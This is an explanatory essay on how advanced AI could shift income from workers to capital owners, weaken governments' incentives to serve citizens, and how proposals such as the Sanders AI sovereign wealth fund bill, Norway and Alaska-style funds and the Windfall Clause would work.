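Ricardo changed his mind about machines late in life and concluded that they could hurt workers. The economist Paul Krugman calls the process Ricardo described "capital-biased technological change", which raises the demand for capital and reduces the demand for labour. It can lower wages even while GDP grows.

Trammell and Patel argue in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that with advanced AI and robots, almost all income would eventually go to the owners of capital. In the past, growing wealth among the rich partly corrected itself. As owners accumulated equipment, each piece earned less and the workers who used it earned more, because a third hammer adds little for someone with two hands. This correction disappears if robots can use the hammers.

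The outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily firms can replace workers with machines. If wages rise by 10 per cent relative to the cost of machines and firms respond by using 20 per cent more machines per worker, the elasticity is 2. The table uses a standard formula in which capital starts with 30 per cent of income. Capital's income divided by labour's is 3/7 × k^((σ−1)/σ), where k is the number of machines per worker relative to its starting level and σ is the elasticity.

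| Machines per worker | Capital's share, elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as at the start | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 4 times as many | 10% | 30% | 46% |
| 100 times as many | 0.4% | 30% | 81% |

Most past estimates put the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour below 1, which is why Trammell and Patel think inequality from saving alone used to correct itself. They expect AI to raise the elasticity well above 1. Wages could still rise even as labour's share of income fell. With an elasticity of 2 and 100 times as many machines, labour's share falls from 70 to 19 per cent, but output per worker is almost 14 times higher, so wages are 3.7 times what they were. Workers would still be far behind the owners of machines.

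The economist Brian Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that capital's share may rise, perhaps to 60 or 70 per cent, but doubts that it will approach 100. It would do so only if machines could replace people perfectly in every task, or if owners found it worthwhile to keep adding machines forever. Shortages of land or energy could reduce the return on new machines until people stopped investing.

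Rapid progress also makes AI equipment obsolete. An investor who wants a 5 per cent return on a $100,000 machine needs it to earn $15,000 in a year when it loses 10 per cent of its value, but $45,000 if a better model makes it lose 40 per cent. Albrecht's objection is strong for the years in which people still do useful work, but he agrees that labour's share would fall to zero if machines eventually did everything better and more cheaply.

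AI developers may not earn high profits even if capital receives a large share of income. In the model in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026), capital's share of income approaches 100 per cent while the share earned by AI software approaches zero, because hardware or human skills remain scarce. Once software is plentiful, the owners of chips, power stations and land receive the income.

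Few people own much of the capital that would become more valuable in an automated economy. Trammell and Patel report that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt, and that 42 per cent owned no shares in 2022. Poorer households that do have wealth often hold it in their homes, which would contribute little to such an economy. Many of the fastest-growing AI companies also stay private for years, during which only founders, employees and large investors can buy in. In the United States, private firms' share of corporate capital rose from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent. Trammell and Patel also expect poor countries to stop catching up with rich ones, because these countries have grown by pairing underused workers with imported machines, and those workers would no longer be needed.

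## Whether AI income could free states from needing their people

Most governments get most of their revenue from taxes that depend on their people's work. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) argue that this dependence is the main reason governments look after their people, and that AI could remove it. A rentier state, which is funded mainly by resource income rather than by taxing its people's work, can neglect its people and still fund itself. They expect AI to put many more governments in that position, and companies as well.

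1. States and companies invest in people mainly because they need their work and taxes.
2. Income from a natural resource weakens that need.
3. AI that replaces labour would produce income of the same kind.
4. No other force would restore the incentive to invest in people.
5. Ordinary people would therefore lose their bargaining power, and then their living standards.

### Being useful and being treated well

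Drago and Laine illustrate the first premise with Silicon Valley, where companies have offered staff free meals and laundry because rivals were eager to hire them. They argue that governments build schools and fair courts for a similar reason, since educated people with secure property earn more and pay more tax. They also cite the historian Ian Morris, who argues that social values change with technology. Most farming societies were rigid hierarchies, while industrial states needed educated workers, prosperous consumers and enough freedom for scientists and entrepreneurs.

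Employers who need people can force them to work, as the Spanish did at Potosí. Being needed gives people bargaining power only if they can refuse or leave. People whom nobody needed could fare just as badly. Georgia wanted the Cherokee's land rather than their labour, and expelled them.

### What oil did to governments

American silver helped the Spanish Crown get its way with parliament, but one monarchy is weak evidence for a general rule, and oil-producing states offer a larger sample. Ross (2015), in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, reviews hundreds of studies and finds strong evidence that oil and gas make authoritarian governments last longer, increase certain types of corruption, and help trigger violent conflict in low- and middle-income countries.

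The usual explanation for why these governments last longer is that oil money lets rulers keep taxes low and spend generously, so people have less reason to demand a say. Hossein Mahdavy presented an early version of this idea in a 1970 study, largely about Iran. Ross describes an experiment with 1,863 Indonesian villagers that tested part of it. The version based on taxation led villagers to monitor their officials more closely, but the version based on a windfall did not.

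In 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged the idea that resource wealth promotes autocracy. Something in a country's history might make it both autocratic and dependent on oil, so they compared each country with its own past, using data from 1800 to 2006. They found no general resource curse and concluded that only eight of 53 states that relied on resources might have suffered from one.

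Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the data and found that Haber and Menaldo were right about the period up to the 1970s but wrong about the years since. Having oil did little to protect rulers until they captured the income from it. Before 1918, no country produced $100 worth of oil per head in a year, and only four did in 1949. Until the late 1960s, a handful of international companies captured most of the rent from oil outside the West. Governments then nationalised the industry or renegotiated the contracts. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without substantial oil became democratic at almost exactly the same rate. After 1980, countries without substantial oil did so at more than twice the rate of countries with it.

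In *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, Blanco, O'Connor and Nugent (2016) dispute this. They found no robust long-run link between oil rents and any of three measures of democracy from 1974 to 2008, even after 1980. For the most widely used measure, however, they had to leave out nine countries whose scores never changed, including Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. If oil hinders democracy by preventing political change, its effect may have been strongest in these countries. Their omission weakens the result for this measure but not for the other two, which covered them.

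Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022), in *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, tested what happens when oil runs down. They followed 36 countries whose output peaked and then fell for at least ten years. Before the peak, the countries' democracy scores moved in line with the group average. Ten years after it, 33 of the 36 were more democratic, and after 15 years their scores had risen by about nine percentage points relative to the trend. Government revenue fell, protests for democracy increased and elections became more competitive. Some other event could have coincided with the peaks, but only if it did so in many countries at different dates. These countries still remained much less democratic than those without oil.

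Michael Ross wrote or co-wrote the review and both studies that support a curse, so the three are not independent. In *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse*, Schmoll and Swenson also see substantial evidence that oil wealth stabilises authoritarian rule, though they report that scholars still disagree about whether the curse exists. The evidence that oil undermines existing democracies is much more mixed. In *Ballots over Barrels*, Swenson and Schmoll find that oil has not fundamentally transformed politics in Guyana, despite a very large discovery there.

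The historical cases therefore support the second premise better than any other, if the government itself controls the income and the country is not already a democracy. But Ross finds that oil and gas are the only resources consistently associated with less democracy and worse institutions. Nobody has carefully tested why other minerals differ, so a government funded by AI taxes might come to resemble either an oil state or a copper exporter.

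### Norway, Oman and Equatorial Guinea

When Norway discovered oil, it had been a stable democracy since 1905. According to the Norwegian economist Steinar Holden, whom Drago and Laine quote, it had a well-functioning bureaucracy with little corruption. It invested the oil money in a public fund and became one of the richest countries in the world. Drago and Laine contrast it with the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which has minerals worth an estimated $24 trillion and is one of the world's five poorest countries.

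A reader of *The Intelligence Curse* objected on LessWrong that the two countries differ in too many other ways to prove that institutions made the difference. But wider comparisons also suggest that institutions matter. In *Oil discoveries and democracy*, Masi and Ricciuti find that oil's political effect varies by country. According to Drago and Laine's summary, most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

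Norway's government gets about 30 per cent of its revenue from oil, almost the same share that Philip II got from silver at its peak. Their politics are very different, which suggests that existing institutions matter more than the size of the windfall. But Norway is not a rentier state, because much of the other 70 per cent depends on its people's work. Its example shows that a democracy can handle extra income, but does not show that one would survive if its citizens' work were worth nothing.

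Oil-rich autocracies also differ in how much their people benefit. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource rents per head, just over $8,000 a year between 1995 and 2014, and each had a single ruler from the 1970s onwards. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell only from 263 to 109. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whose comparison Drago and Laine quote, argue that rulers pay for welfare when they face a credible threat of revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that such a threat would help people for long, because a ruler who gives in can later change his mind, and advanced AI would make it easier to detect and suppress a revolt.

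### How much work would AI have to replace?

AI would affect a government's incentives more directly than oil does. Suppose a government taxes wages at 30 per cent, and extra schooling for one child costs it 10.

| Situation | Increase in the child's lifetime wages | Extra tax | Government's gain after paying for the schooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| No resource income | 50 | 15 | +5 |
| Large oil income | 50 | 15 | +5 |
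| AI can do much of the work | 20 | 6 | −4 |

With oil, the government can more easily do without the 5, but a ruler who wanted as much money as possible would still provide the schooling. He might refuse for political reasons, such as a fear that educated people would oppose him. With AI, the child would still gain twice what the schooling costs, but the government would lose money by paying for it.

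Drago and Laine's third premise is that AI and robots will do the vast majority of paid work better, faster or more cheaply than people can. This has no historical precedent. Silver, gold and frontier land all increased the demand for workers. The oil industry may employ few people, but it leaves everyone else as capable of useful work as before.

The remaining work could still matter a great deal. Drago and Laine cite a model by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which wages collapse as automation continues. In another version, machines rapidly take over most tasks but then stop advancing, and wages fall sharply before recovering. They also quote the researcher Matthew Barnett, who guesses that wages have roughly a one in three chance of falling below subsistence before 2045, and a two in three chance before 2125.

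Suppose 100 architects each design one building a year, and AI then takes over 95 per cent of the work. The architects still do the remaining 5 per cent, such as settling disputes with clients, so together they can design 2,000 buildings a year. If lower prices lead customers to order 2,000, every architect keeps a job, and producing any more designs with the AI would take more of their time than they have. If customers order only 400, 20 architects are enough and the other 80 are out of work.

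The number of people who do indispensable work may matter more politically than the number of tasks that still require people. An oil state needs engineers but can neglect most other people, and a government that needed only a twentieth of its population could do the same. Neglecting people would be much harder if nearly everyone did a small amount of indispensable work.

The income from AI also has to reach the government. A state that owns an oilfield can sell the oil or charge a royalty, but it has no such claim on a model owned by a company abroad. If Portuguese firms replaced their staff with a model run from California, Portugal would lose the taxes on those workers' wages while most of the profit went to the United States. Its government would be short of money and would still need its people. Even governments that host AI companies are far from getting most of their revenue from them.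 Drago and Laine report that all corporate taxes together made up 11.5 per cent of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022. They suggest that a revenue mix more like an oil state's would be a sign that the intelligence curse is taking hold.

### Votes, taxes, shares and rival states

Citizens can vote whether or not anyone needs their work. Retired people do little paid work, yet elected governments pay them pensions. California taxed Chinese miners, who could not vote, while Congress let citizens mine for free. Drago and Laine agree that democracy is probably necessary for escaping the curse, but they think its strength comes partly from rulers' need for workers and soldiers. Spain's unpaid regiments could mutiny, for example, but an army of obedient machines might never mutiny. Pensioners are also an imperfect comparison, because most working voters expect to retire and want pensions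 to continue.

A government could tax capital once there were few wages left to tax. A 30 per cent tax on a national income of 1,000 would raise 300 whether the income was split between workers and owners of capital or went entirely to the owners. But in the second case the government would depend on the owners, who could threaten to build their next data centre elsewhere. The government would also have to want to share the money. Drago and Laine expect AI companies to become as powerful as states, and they cite *The Great Leveler*, a history which argues that all large past reductions in inequality came from total war, revolution, state collapse or pandemics.

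Broad share ownership would spread the income more directly and make most people taxpayers again. But small shareholders have less bargaining power than workers. A strike stops production, but when someone sells a few shares, another investor buys them and production continues. Shareholders also rely on the government to protect their property, which may fail to do so. Many Californio families had valid titles to their ranches and still lost most of the land.

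Competition between states could make matters worse. Drago and Laine draw on *Anarchy as Architect*, by McInnes and colleagues, which argues that states have to adopt social arrangements that keep them competitive. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite had the best weapons, and power became centralised. Iron later let states equip mass armies, and power spread out again. Industrial competition rewarded countries with educated and fairly free populations. If AI does the work and the fighting, a country that spends its taxes on a basic income may fall behind one that spends them on data centres.

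How far a state that pays a basic income falls behind its rivals depends on what the income costs. If supporting everyone at today's standard takes 40 per cent of national income, and national income then rises tenfold, the same support takes 4 per cent. A rival that spent that 4 per cent on data centres would have only a fairly small advantage. Drago and Laine accept that abundance would ease the pressure, but point out that neither greed nor rivalry between states has a natural stopping point. The fourth premise is therefore too strong. Votes and shared ownership could protect people, but there is little historical evidence that they would if people had no work to withhold.

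### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) reaches a conclusion similar to Drago and Laine's from a broader argument. It says that economies, states and cultures serve people's interests partly because people deliberately steer them, for example by voting or striking, and, less obviously, because these systems cannot work without human labour and thought. AI could weaken both kinds of influence without any sudden takeover. The paper warns that a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to keep its citizens represented.

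Drago and Laine worry mostly about the people and organisations that control AI. Kulveit and colleagues think those in control may lose it too, because companies that let AI make decisions will outcompete those that insist on human oversight. They also expect a loss of influence in one area to cause losses in others. A company that profits from replacing workers can spend the money on lobbying and changing public opinion, which makes it harder to pass laws that protect workers. Expecting automation could also speed it up, since people and firms have less reason to pay for training in work that AI may soon do.

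People could lose influence without becoming poor. Kulveit and colleagues describe a "relative" disempowerment, in which people live comfortably on investments or government payments while AI systems make more and more of the economy's decisions. Similarly, Drago and Laine's best case resembles a richer and more unequal Norway in which hardly anyone can rise through their own efforts. The loss of influence and the fall in living standards are therefore separate steps in their argument, and the second is less certain.

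Kulveit and colleagues describe a worse case, in which AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and necessities become unaffordable even though the economy is growing. Supporting everyone would then cost far more than 4 per cent of national income. English masons experienced a milder loss of buying power during the price revolution, when prices rose much faster than their pay.

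Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such accounts include feedback that makes the problem worse but none that corrects it, and he thinks they also leave out conflict. People act on what they expect. Depositors who expect a bank to fail, for example, can bring it down by withdrawing their money. Workers who expect to lose their jobs could likewise organise while employers still need them. Victoria's gold miners won the vote soon after soldiers crushed their revolt.

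Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice the danger and work together to stop it. They argue that people may fail because the pressures on the economy, politics and culture reinforce one another. Jedlička gives good reasons to doubt that the decline would be smooth, but conflict could also end in repression.

### If institutions set the pace

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan take a different view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what AI can do. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones, which would leave people with important work for longer. They recommend reforming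 institutions and making society more resilient.

Drago and Laine accept that regulation, unions and sceptical managers could slow adoption, but they believe competition will eventually overcome these obstacles because companies that keep their staff will lose business to those that replace them with AI. Their argument is more plausible for firms that sell software abroad than for courts, schools or hospitals, which face fewer rivals. Slow adoption would not disprove the third premise, since AI could still replace most work in the end. But it would give people more time to secure a legal claim to some of the income from AI while employers and governments still needed them.

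## Proposals for a public share of AI income

Politicians and AI companies have begun to propose ways to give people a claim on AI income before their work loses its value. Most proposals copy the sovereign wealth funds of Norway and Alaska, state-owned investment funds built from oil revenue.

### Norway's oil fund

Norway claimed the seabed off its coast for the state in 1963, six years before drillers found its first large oilfield. Companies needed a state licence to look for oil. The state takes most of its share by taxing oil profits at 78 per cent, compared with 22 per cent for other businesses. It also owns two thirds of the oil company Equinor and direct stakes in many fields, where it pays the same fraction of the costs as it receives of the income. It has phased out royalties.

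If a field yields oil worth 1,000 and costs 400 to run, the company pays 468 in tax and keeps 132. If the costs are 900, it pays 78 and keeps 22, so the field still opens. A royalty of one fifth of output, like Spain's, would take 200, which is more than the 100 left after costs, so the field would not open.

Norway's government pays its net oil income into a fund it set up in 1990, which invests only abroad. This keeps the money from driving up Norwegian wages and prices, as resource income does in Dutch disease. Since 2001 a guideline has limited spending from the fund, averaged over several years, to the fund's expected return after inflation. The government first put that return at 4 per cent and lowered the estimate to 3 per cent in 2017.

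Norway's fund now holds well over $2 trillion, or more than $390,000 per citizen, according to *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026). Three per cent of that is nearly $12,000 a year for each Norwegian. The money helps to pay for the government budget and is not paid directly to citizens.

### Alaska's dividend

When Alaska became a state in 1959, it gained the right to choose more than 100 million acres of federal land. Its choices included Prudhoe Bay, where drillers struck oil in 1968. The state leased the land to oil companies for a royalty of an eighth of output. A 1969 lease sale raised $900 million, which the legislature spent within a few years.

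In 1976 Alaska's voters amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties and lease payments into a Permanent Fund. The legislature can spend the fund's earnings but not its principal. With a royalty of an eighth, a quarter share is only about 3 per cent of the oil's value, and most of the state's other oil income went into its budget. Even so, the fund has grown to $91 billion, according to Fortune's *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers* (2026), or about $120,000 per resident.

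Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend from its Permanent Fund since 1982. The original formula, which was written into law, gave them about half of the fund's average earnings over five years. It did not protect the dividend when oil revenue fell and the state ran short of money. In 2016 the governor cut the dividend to help balance the budget. Since 2018 the legislature has drawn about 5 per cent of the fund's average value each year and decided how much of that to pay out. The dividend was $3,284 in 2022, $1,312 in 2023, $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025. Five per cent of the fund's present value would be about $6,000 per resident, so most of the yearly draw now pays for government.

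### The Sanders bill

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in June 2026. It would give a federal fund half the shares of every company with more than $200 million a year in AI sales. The bill covers data centres, AI chips, advanced robots and models trained with at least 10²⁵ calculations, so both Nvidia and Anthropic would have to contribute. The fund's success would therefore depend less on predicting which part of the industry will capture the rent. Companies with other businesses, such as Amazon, would have 90 days to separate their AI operations.

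The companies would pay in newly issued shares. A company with 100 shares would issue another 100 to the fund, and someone who owned 10 per cent of it would then own 5 per cent. The company would spend no cash, and its existing shareholders would bear the whole cost.

A seven-member commission, with at most four members from any one party, would manage the fund. It would vote the fund's shares and appoint as many directors as those shares allowed. Those directors could put workers' welfare, public safety, competition or the environment ahead of profit. The commission would have to publish its votes and could not use its shares to coordinate rival companies.

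Congress could spend 5 per cent of the fund's value each year on direct payments and on services such as health care and housing. In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, the senator's office estimates that this would provide more than $1,000 for everyone in America. Five per cent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or slightly over $1,000 per person.

It is much less clear where the cash would come from. The bill bars any payment that would require the fund to sell shares, so the companies would have to pay dividends. Since private shareholders would own the other half, companies would have to distribute $700 billion a year for the fund to receive $350 billion. That is more than two and a half times Nvidia's annual profit at its latest quarterly rate. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, told Semafor that he expects no normal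 dividends from AI companies "for a very long time".

In *Silicon Valley Socialism*, the blogger Cameron (2026) concludes that the government can use its shares to control the companies or to raise money, but cannot keep doing both. This is too strong, because a mature company can pay dividends to an owner who also votes. But the conflict is serious while developers are losing money, because the fund would have to either sell shares and lose votes, or pay out far less than Sanders promises.

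The Senate sent the bill to its Finance Committee on the day Sanders introduced it, and BillTrack50 lists no co-sponsors. Roll Call (2026) judged it unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. The bill will lapse unless it passes before this Congress ends in early January 2027. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) adds that companies or shareholders might challenge such a law as unconstitutional.

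Public support is much stronger. In a June 2026 survey reported by Fortune, about seven in ten Americans agreed that the government should require AI companies to transfer half their stock to a sovereign wealth fund. This is only one survey, and support might fall if people considered the cost to their pensions. Eight large technology companies make up more than 40 per cent of the S&P 500, an index of the biggest listed American companies. A saver with $50,000 in a fund that tracks the index therefore has over $20,000 in those eight. If AI accounted for all of their value, she would lose more than $10,000 and receive about $1,000 a year. Her actual loss would be smaller, because the companies would keep their other businesses.

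### Voluntary shares

President Trump has discussed a voluntary version. In February 2025 he ordered plans for an American sovereign wealth fund, but officials gave up the broader idea that year amid concerns about the national debt. A country with a budget deficit would have to borrow to buy shares, and Trump prefers to ask companies for them. He told Fortune (2026) that he had asked the chief executive of the chipmaker Intel for 10 per cent of the company "for free", and that when the executive agreed at once, he wished he had asked for more. Intel had in fact accepted government grants in exchange for the stake. Buying stakes in AI developers would be far more expensive, since 10 per cent of Anthropic would have cost $150 billion at its stock market debut.

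Trump's advisers disagreed about what to do with any donated shares. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put them into Trump Accounts, the children's investment accounts that a 2025 law created. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a type of sovereign wealth fund. The White House had published no details by July. In October, when TIME magazine asked Trump about taking national stakes in AI companies, he answered, "I might. Maybe I could do that."

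OpenAI raised the idea with the administration in 2025. In April 2026 it published *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, which proposes a "Public Wealth Fund" to give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. The Financial Times later reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had suggested that every leading American developer contribute 5 per cent of its shares to a fund modelled on Alaska's. OpenAI's contribution would be worth about $42.6 billion, according to Tom's Hardware. Fortune (2026) reported that Altman also met Sanders and said he wanted the public to own shares in AI companies but could not support 50 per cent.

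Shares worth $42.6 billion come to about $125 per American. If the fund paid out 5 per cent a year, each person would get about $6. Adding 5 per cent of Anthropic would raise the yearly payment to about $17. Putting OpenAI's shares into accounts for the roughly 3.6 million children born in a single year would instead give each child nearly $12,000, but people born in any other year would get nothing.

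Even these small stakes may never materialise. Executives at Microsoft and Meta responded coolly, and one AI lobbyist told Semafor that no company would make a real effort to carry out the idea. Cameron cites a later newspaper report that Altman had privately rejected giving the government equity.

Anthropic has also suggested national sovereign wealth funds with stakes in AI, to "shape the sector's behavior" and distribute the wealth more widely. Its June 2026 policy framework mentions both such funds and investment accounts for individuals. These are options for governments to consider, and the company has not publicly offered a specific stake in itself.

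| Proposal | What the public would get | Compulsory | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders bill | Half of each large AI company | Yes | Not passed |
| White House talks | Size undecided | No | No published plan |
| OpenAI | Reportedly 5% of each leading developer | No | Early talks, later in doubt |
| Anthropic | National stakes in AI, size unspecified | Undecided | Policy suggestion |

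### A royalty, a profit tax or shares

A government could also charge AI companies a royalty on their revenue or tax their profits more heavily. The table applies each method at 20 per cent to a developer with Anthropic's results for the third quarter of 2026 and its value at its stock market debut, then to two invented quarters. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

| | Third quarter of 2026 | Later boom | Later collapse |
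|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 17 | 40 | 10 |
| Profit or loss | −0.6 | 12 | −4 |
| Value of the company | 1,500 | 2,000 | 200 |
| Royalty on revenue | 3.4 | 8 | 2 |
| Tax on profit | 0 | 2.4 | 0 |
| Dividends on a 20% stake | 0 | up to 2.4 | 0 |
| Value of a 20% stake | 300 | 400 | 40 |

The royalty raises money in every quarter, but it would have increased the third-quarter loss from about $0.6 billion to $4 billion. The royalty has the same fault as Victoria's gold licence, which diggers owed even if they found nothing. A struggling company would owe no profit tax, but the public would also receive nothing from the tax while the company spends everything it earns on new data centres.

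A stake in the company looks worth much more than either, because its price includes the profits investors expect for decades to come. Thomson Reuters reported that Sanders described the stock as "far more valuable" than the profits. But the government gets that money only if it sells, and if it holds the stake through the collapse, the value falls from $300 billion to $40 billion.

A royalty is also the most likely of the three to raise prices. Suppose a service sells for $100 and costs $85 to provide, a margin close to Anthropic's adjusted margin. After a 20 per cent royalty the developer receives $80, so it has to charge at least $106.25 to cover its costs. Some customers would pay that, but others would run an open-weight model themselves and owe no royalty. A profit tax has less effect on prices because the price that earns the most before tax usually earns the most after it. Transferring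 shares doesn't change the cost of serving a customer.

The three proposals also differ in how easily a company can avoid them by moving. A royalty on sales to American customers applies wherever the developer is based. A profit tax is easier to avoid, because a developer can transfer the rights to its model to a subsidiary in a low-tax country and pay that subsidiary for using it. Norway has less of this problem because companies cannot move its oilfields.

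Sanders's bill tries to stop companies from moving abroad to avoid giving up shares. The law could treat a foreign company that took over an American AI business as American if the business's old shareholders owned more than half of the foreign company, or if its managers stayed mainly in the United States along with at least a quarter of its staff, payroll, assets or income. Companies with substantial business in their new home country would be exempt. The rule would also do little to stop founders from starting their next company abroad, which is the more plausible version of the offshoring warning that The Center Square reports.

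### How the share tax affects investment

A transfer of shares would not discourage investment if nobody expected it and everyone believed it would never recur. The Sanders bill, however, would keep affecting companies after the first transfer, because whenever a company issued more shares, including shares to pay its staff, it would have to give the fund an equal number.

Suppose a company is worth 2,000, half owned by the fund and half by private shareholders. The company wants to sell new shares for 200 to build a data centre that will add 300 to its value. It will then be worth 2,300, and the fund will still own half, or 1,150. The new investors need shares worth 200 to recover their money, which leaves 950 for the old private shareholders. They would oppose the data centre because they would lose 50, even though it is worth 50% more than it cost. They would break even only if it added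 400, twice its cost.

The problem disappears if the company pays for the data centre out of past profits, because the fund then bears half the cost as well as receiving half the gain. That helps Nvidia more than a developer with little or no profit. Under the bill, when Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in November, it would have had to give the fund shares worth another $81.3 billion. The bill would therefore make it harder for new developers to compete with rich ones, although fair competition is one of the commission's goals.

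The $200 million threshold creates another obstacle. The founders of a start-up with sales just below it would come out ahead only if growing past it more than doubled the company's value. Exempting shares sold to raise new money, and increasing the public's share gradually with a company's size, would reduce both problems.

### Whether the public has a right to a share

Norway and Alaska owned their oil before any company drilled for it. Companies accepted their lease terms in advance and could work out whether drilling was worthwhile. No government owned an AI model before developers spent billions of dollars training it, so taking a half stake in a developer afterwards looks more like confiscation.

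Sanders argues that AI is also a public resource, because its value comes from books, songs, code and conversations produced over generations. This is a reason for developers to pay something, but it doesn't show why the payment should be half, or why it should go to the federal government instead of the people who produced that material. Much of the value also comes from chips, electricity and research that the companies paid for.

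Owning the oil mattered less than it may seem, though. Norway added its special tax on oil profits in 1975, after the price had jumped and companies had already invested under lower taxes. Governments also tax the profits of restaurants and software firms without claiming to own them, so they need no special theory of ownership to tax AI profits. Taking shares that people already hold is harder to justify, partly because those people may not have received the windfall.

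If an early investor sells Anthropic shares at a high price and the government takes half the company the following year, the loss falls on the buyer, which may be a pension fund. A share tax aimed at the windfall therefore works best before a company's shares are widely traded. A capital gains tax can still capture some of the early investor's profit after the sale.

### A government that owns what it regulates

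Sanders's office argues that if AI companies lost value, "the companies would bear the losses, not the federal government". The government would have paid nothing for its shares, but people who had come to rely on $1,000 a year would get about $150 if AI shares fell by 85 per cent, as Cisco's did after the internet boom. Norway spreads its money across thousands of companies around the world, so no single industry can do that much damage. An AI fund could do the same by gradually selling AI shares and buying others, but each sale would reduce its votes in the companies it was meant to influence.

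A government that owns shares in AI companies might also regulate those companies weakly. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) calculates that a 2 per cent stake in a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion, which gives the government a reason to help the company grow. Suppose delaying a dangerous model would reduce the value of a $1.5 trillion developer by a tenth. A government with 5 per cent of the shares would lose $7.5 billion, while one with half would lose $75 billion.

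The United States government already has some of this incentive because it taxes corporate profits at 21 per cent. The bill would also protect its commissioners from dismissal without cause, forbid them to own AI shares, and make public safety one of their duties. These rules would help, but they cover only the people voting the shares. Congress would still decide how to regulate AI, and if regulation reduced the public's payments, its members would have to explain why to voters.

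Zuckerman suspects that AI developers offer shares as insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own trouble making a profit. OpenAI's reported offer of 5 per cent came days after Washington delayed the release of its GPT-5.6 model. The delay cannot have been the original motive, because Altman had pitched a public stake the year before, but it may have influenced the timing. OpenAI's stated aim, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026), is to let the general public share in AI's success.

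Senator Elizabeth Warren fears that a government with a stake in an AI developer would be under pressure to rescue it if it were failing, according to Quartz. Sanders's bill prohibits using the fund's money for a bailout. Congress could still pay for one with other money, and might be more willing to do so if every voter were a part-owner. The conflict of interest would be smaller if the fund held non-voting shares, could sell them freely and had no role in regulation. But the public would then lack the control that Sanders considers one of the main purposes of his bill.

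### People in other countries

All of the American proposals would pay Americans. Yet developers trained their models on writing from many countries, and AI may replace workers in all of them. A translator in Kenya could lose her income to an American model and have no right to payments from the fund.

Other governments can also buy shares. In 2026 Britain launched a £500 million fund, worth about $675 million, to invest in domestic AI start-ups and reduce its dependence on foreign AI. The same money would have bought less than 0.05 per cent of Anthropic at its debut. The fund may make a good profit if it picks successful companies early, but it cannot give Britain much of the income from today's largest AI companies. A country too poor to invest would have to rely on taxing AI sales within its borders, which would make the services more expensive for its people.

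An older proposal was meant to benefit a wider group of people. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe and colleagues, 2020) suggested that AI companies sign a binding promise, before they knew who would succeed, to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits for the benefit of humanity. It measured profits as a share of world output. In one illustrative schedule, a company owes nothing on profits up to 0.1 per cent of world output, 1 per cent of profits between 0.1 and 1 per cent of world output, 20 per cent of profits between 1 and 10 per cent, and 50 per cent of profits above 10 per cent.

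World output is now roughly $120 trillion a year, so payments would start at profits of $120 billion. At its latest quarterly rate, Nvidia earns about $261 billion a year and would owe 1 per cent of the $141 billion above the threshold, or $1.4 billion. A company that earned $5 trillion would owe about $771 billion. A company would therefore pay little unless it became richer than any in history, which should make the promise easier to sign early. No major developer is known to have signed such a promise, and signing would cost a company more as it came closer to such profits.
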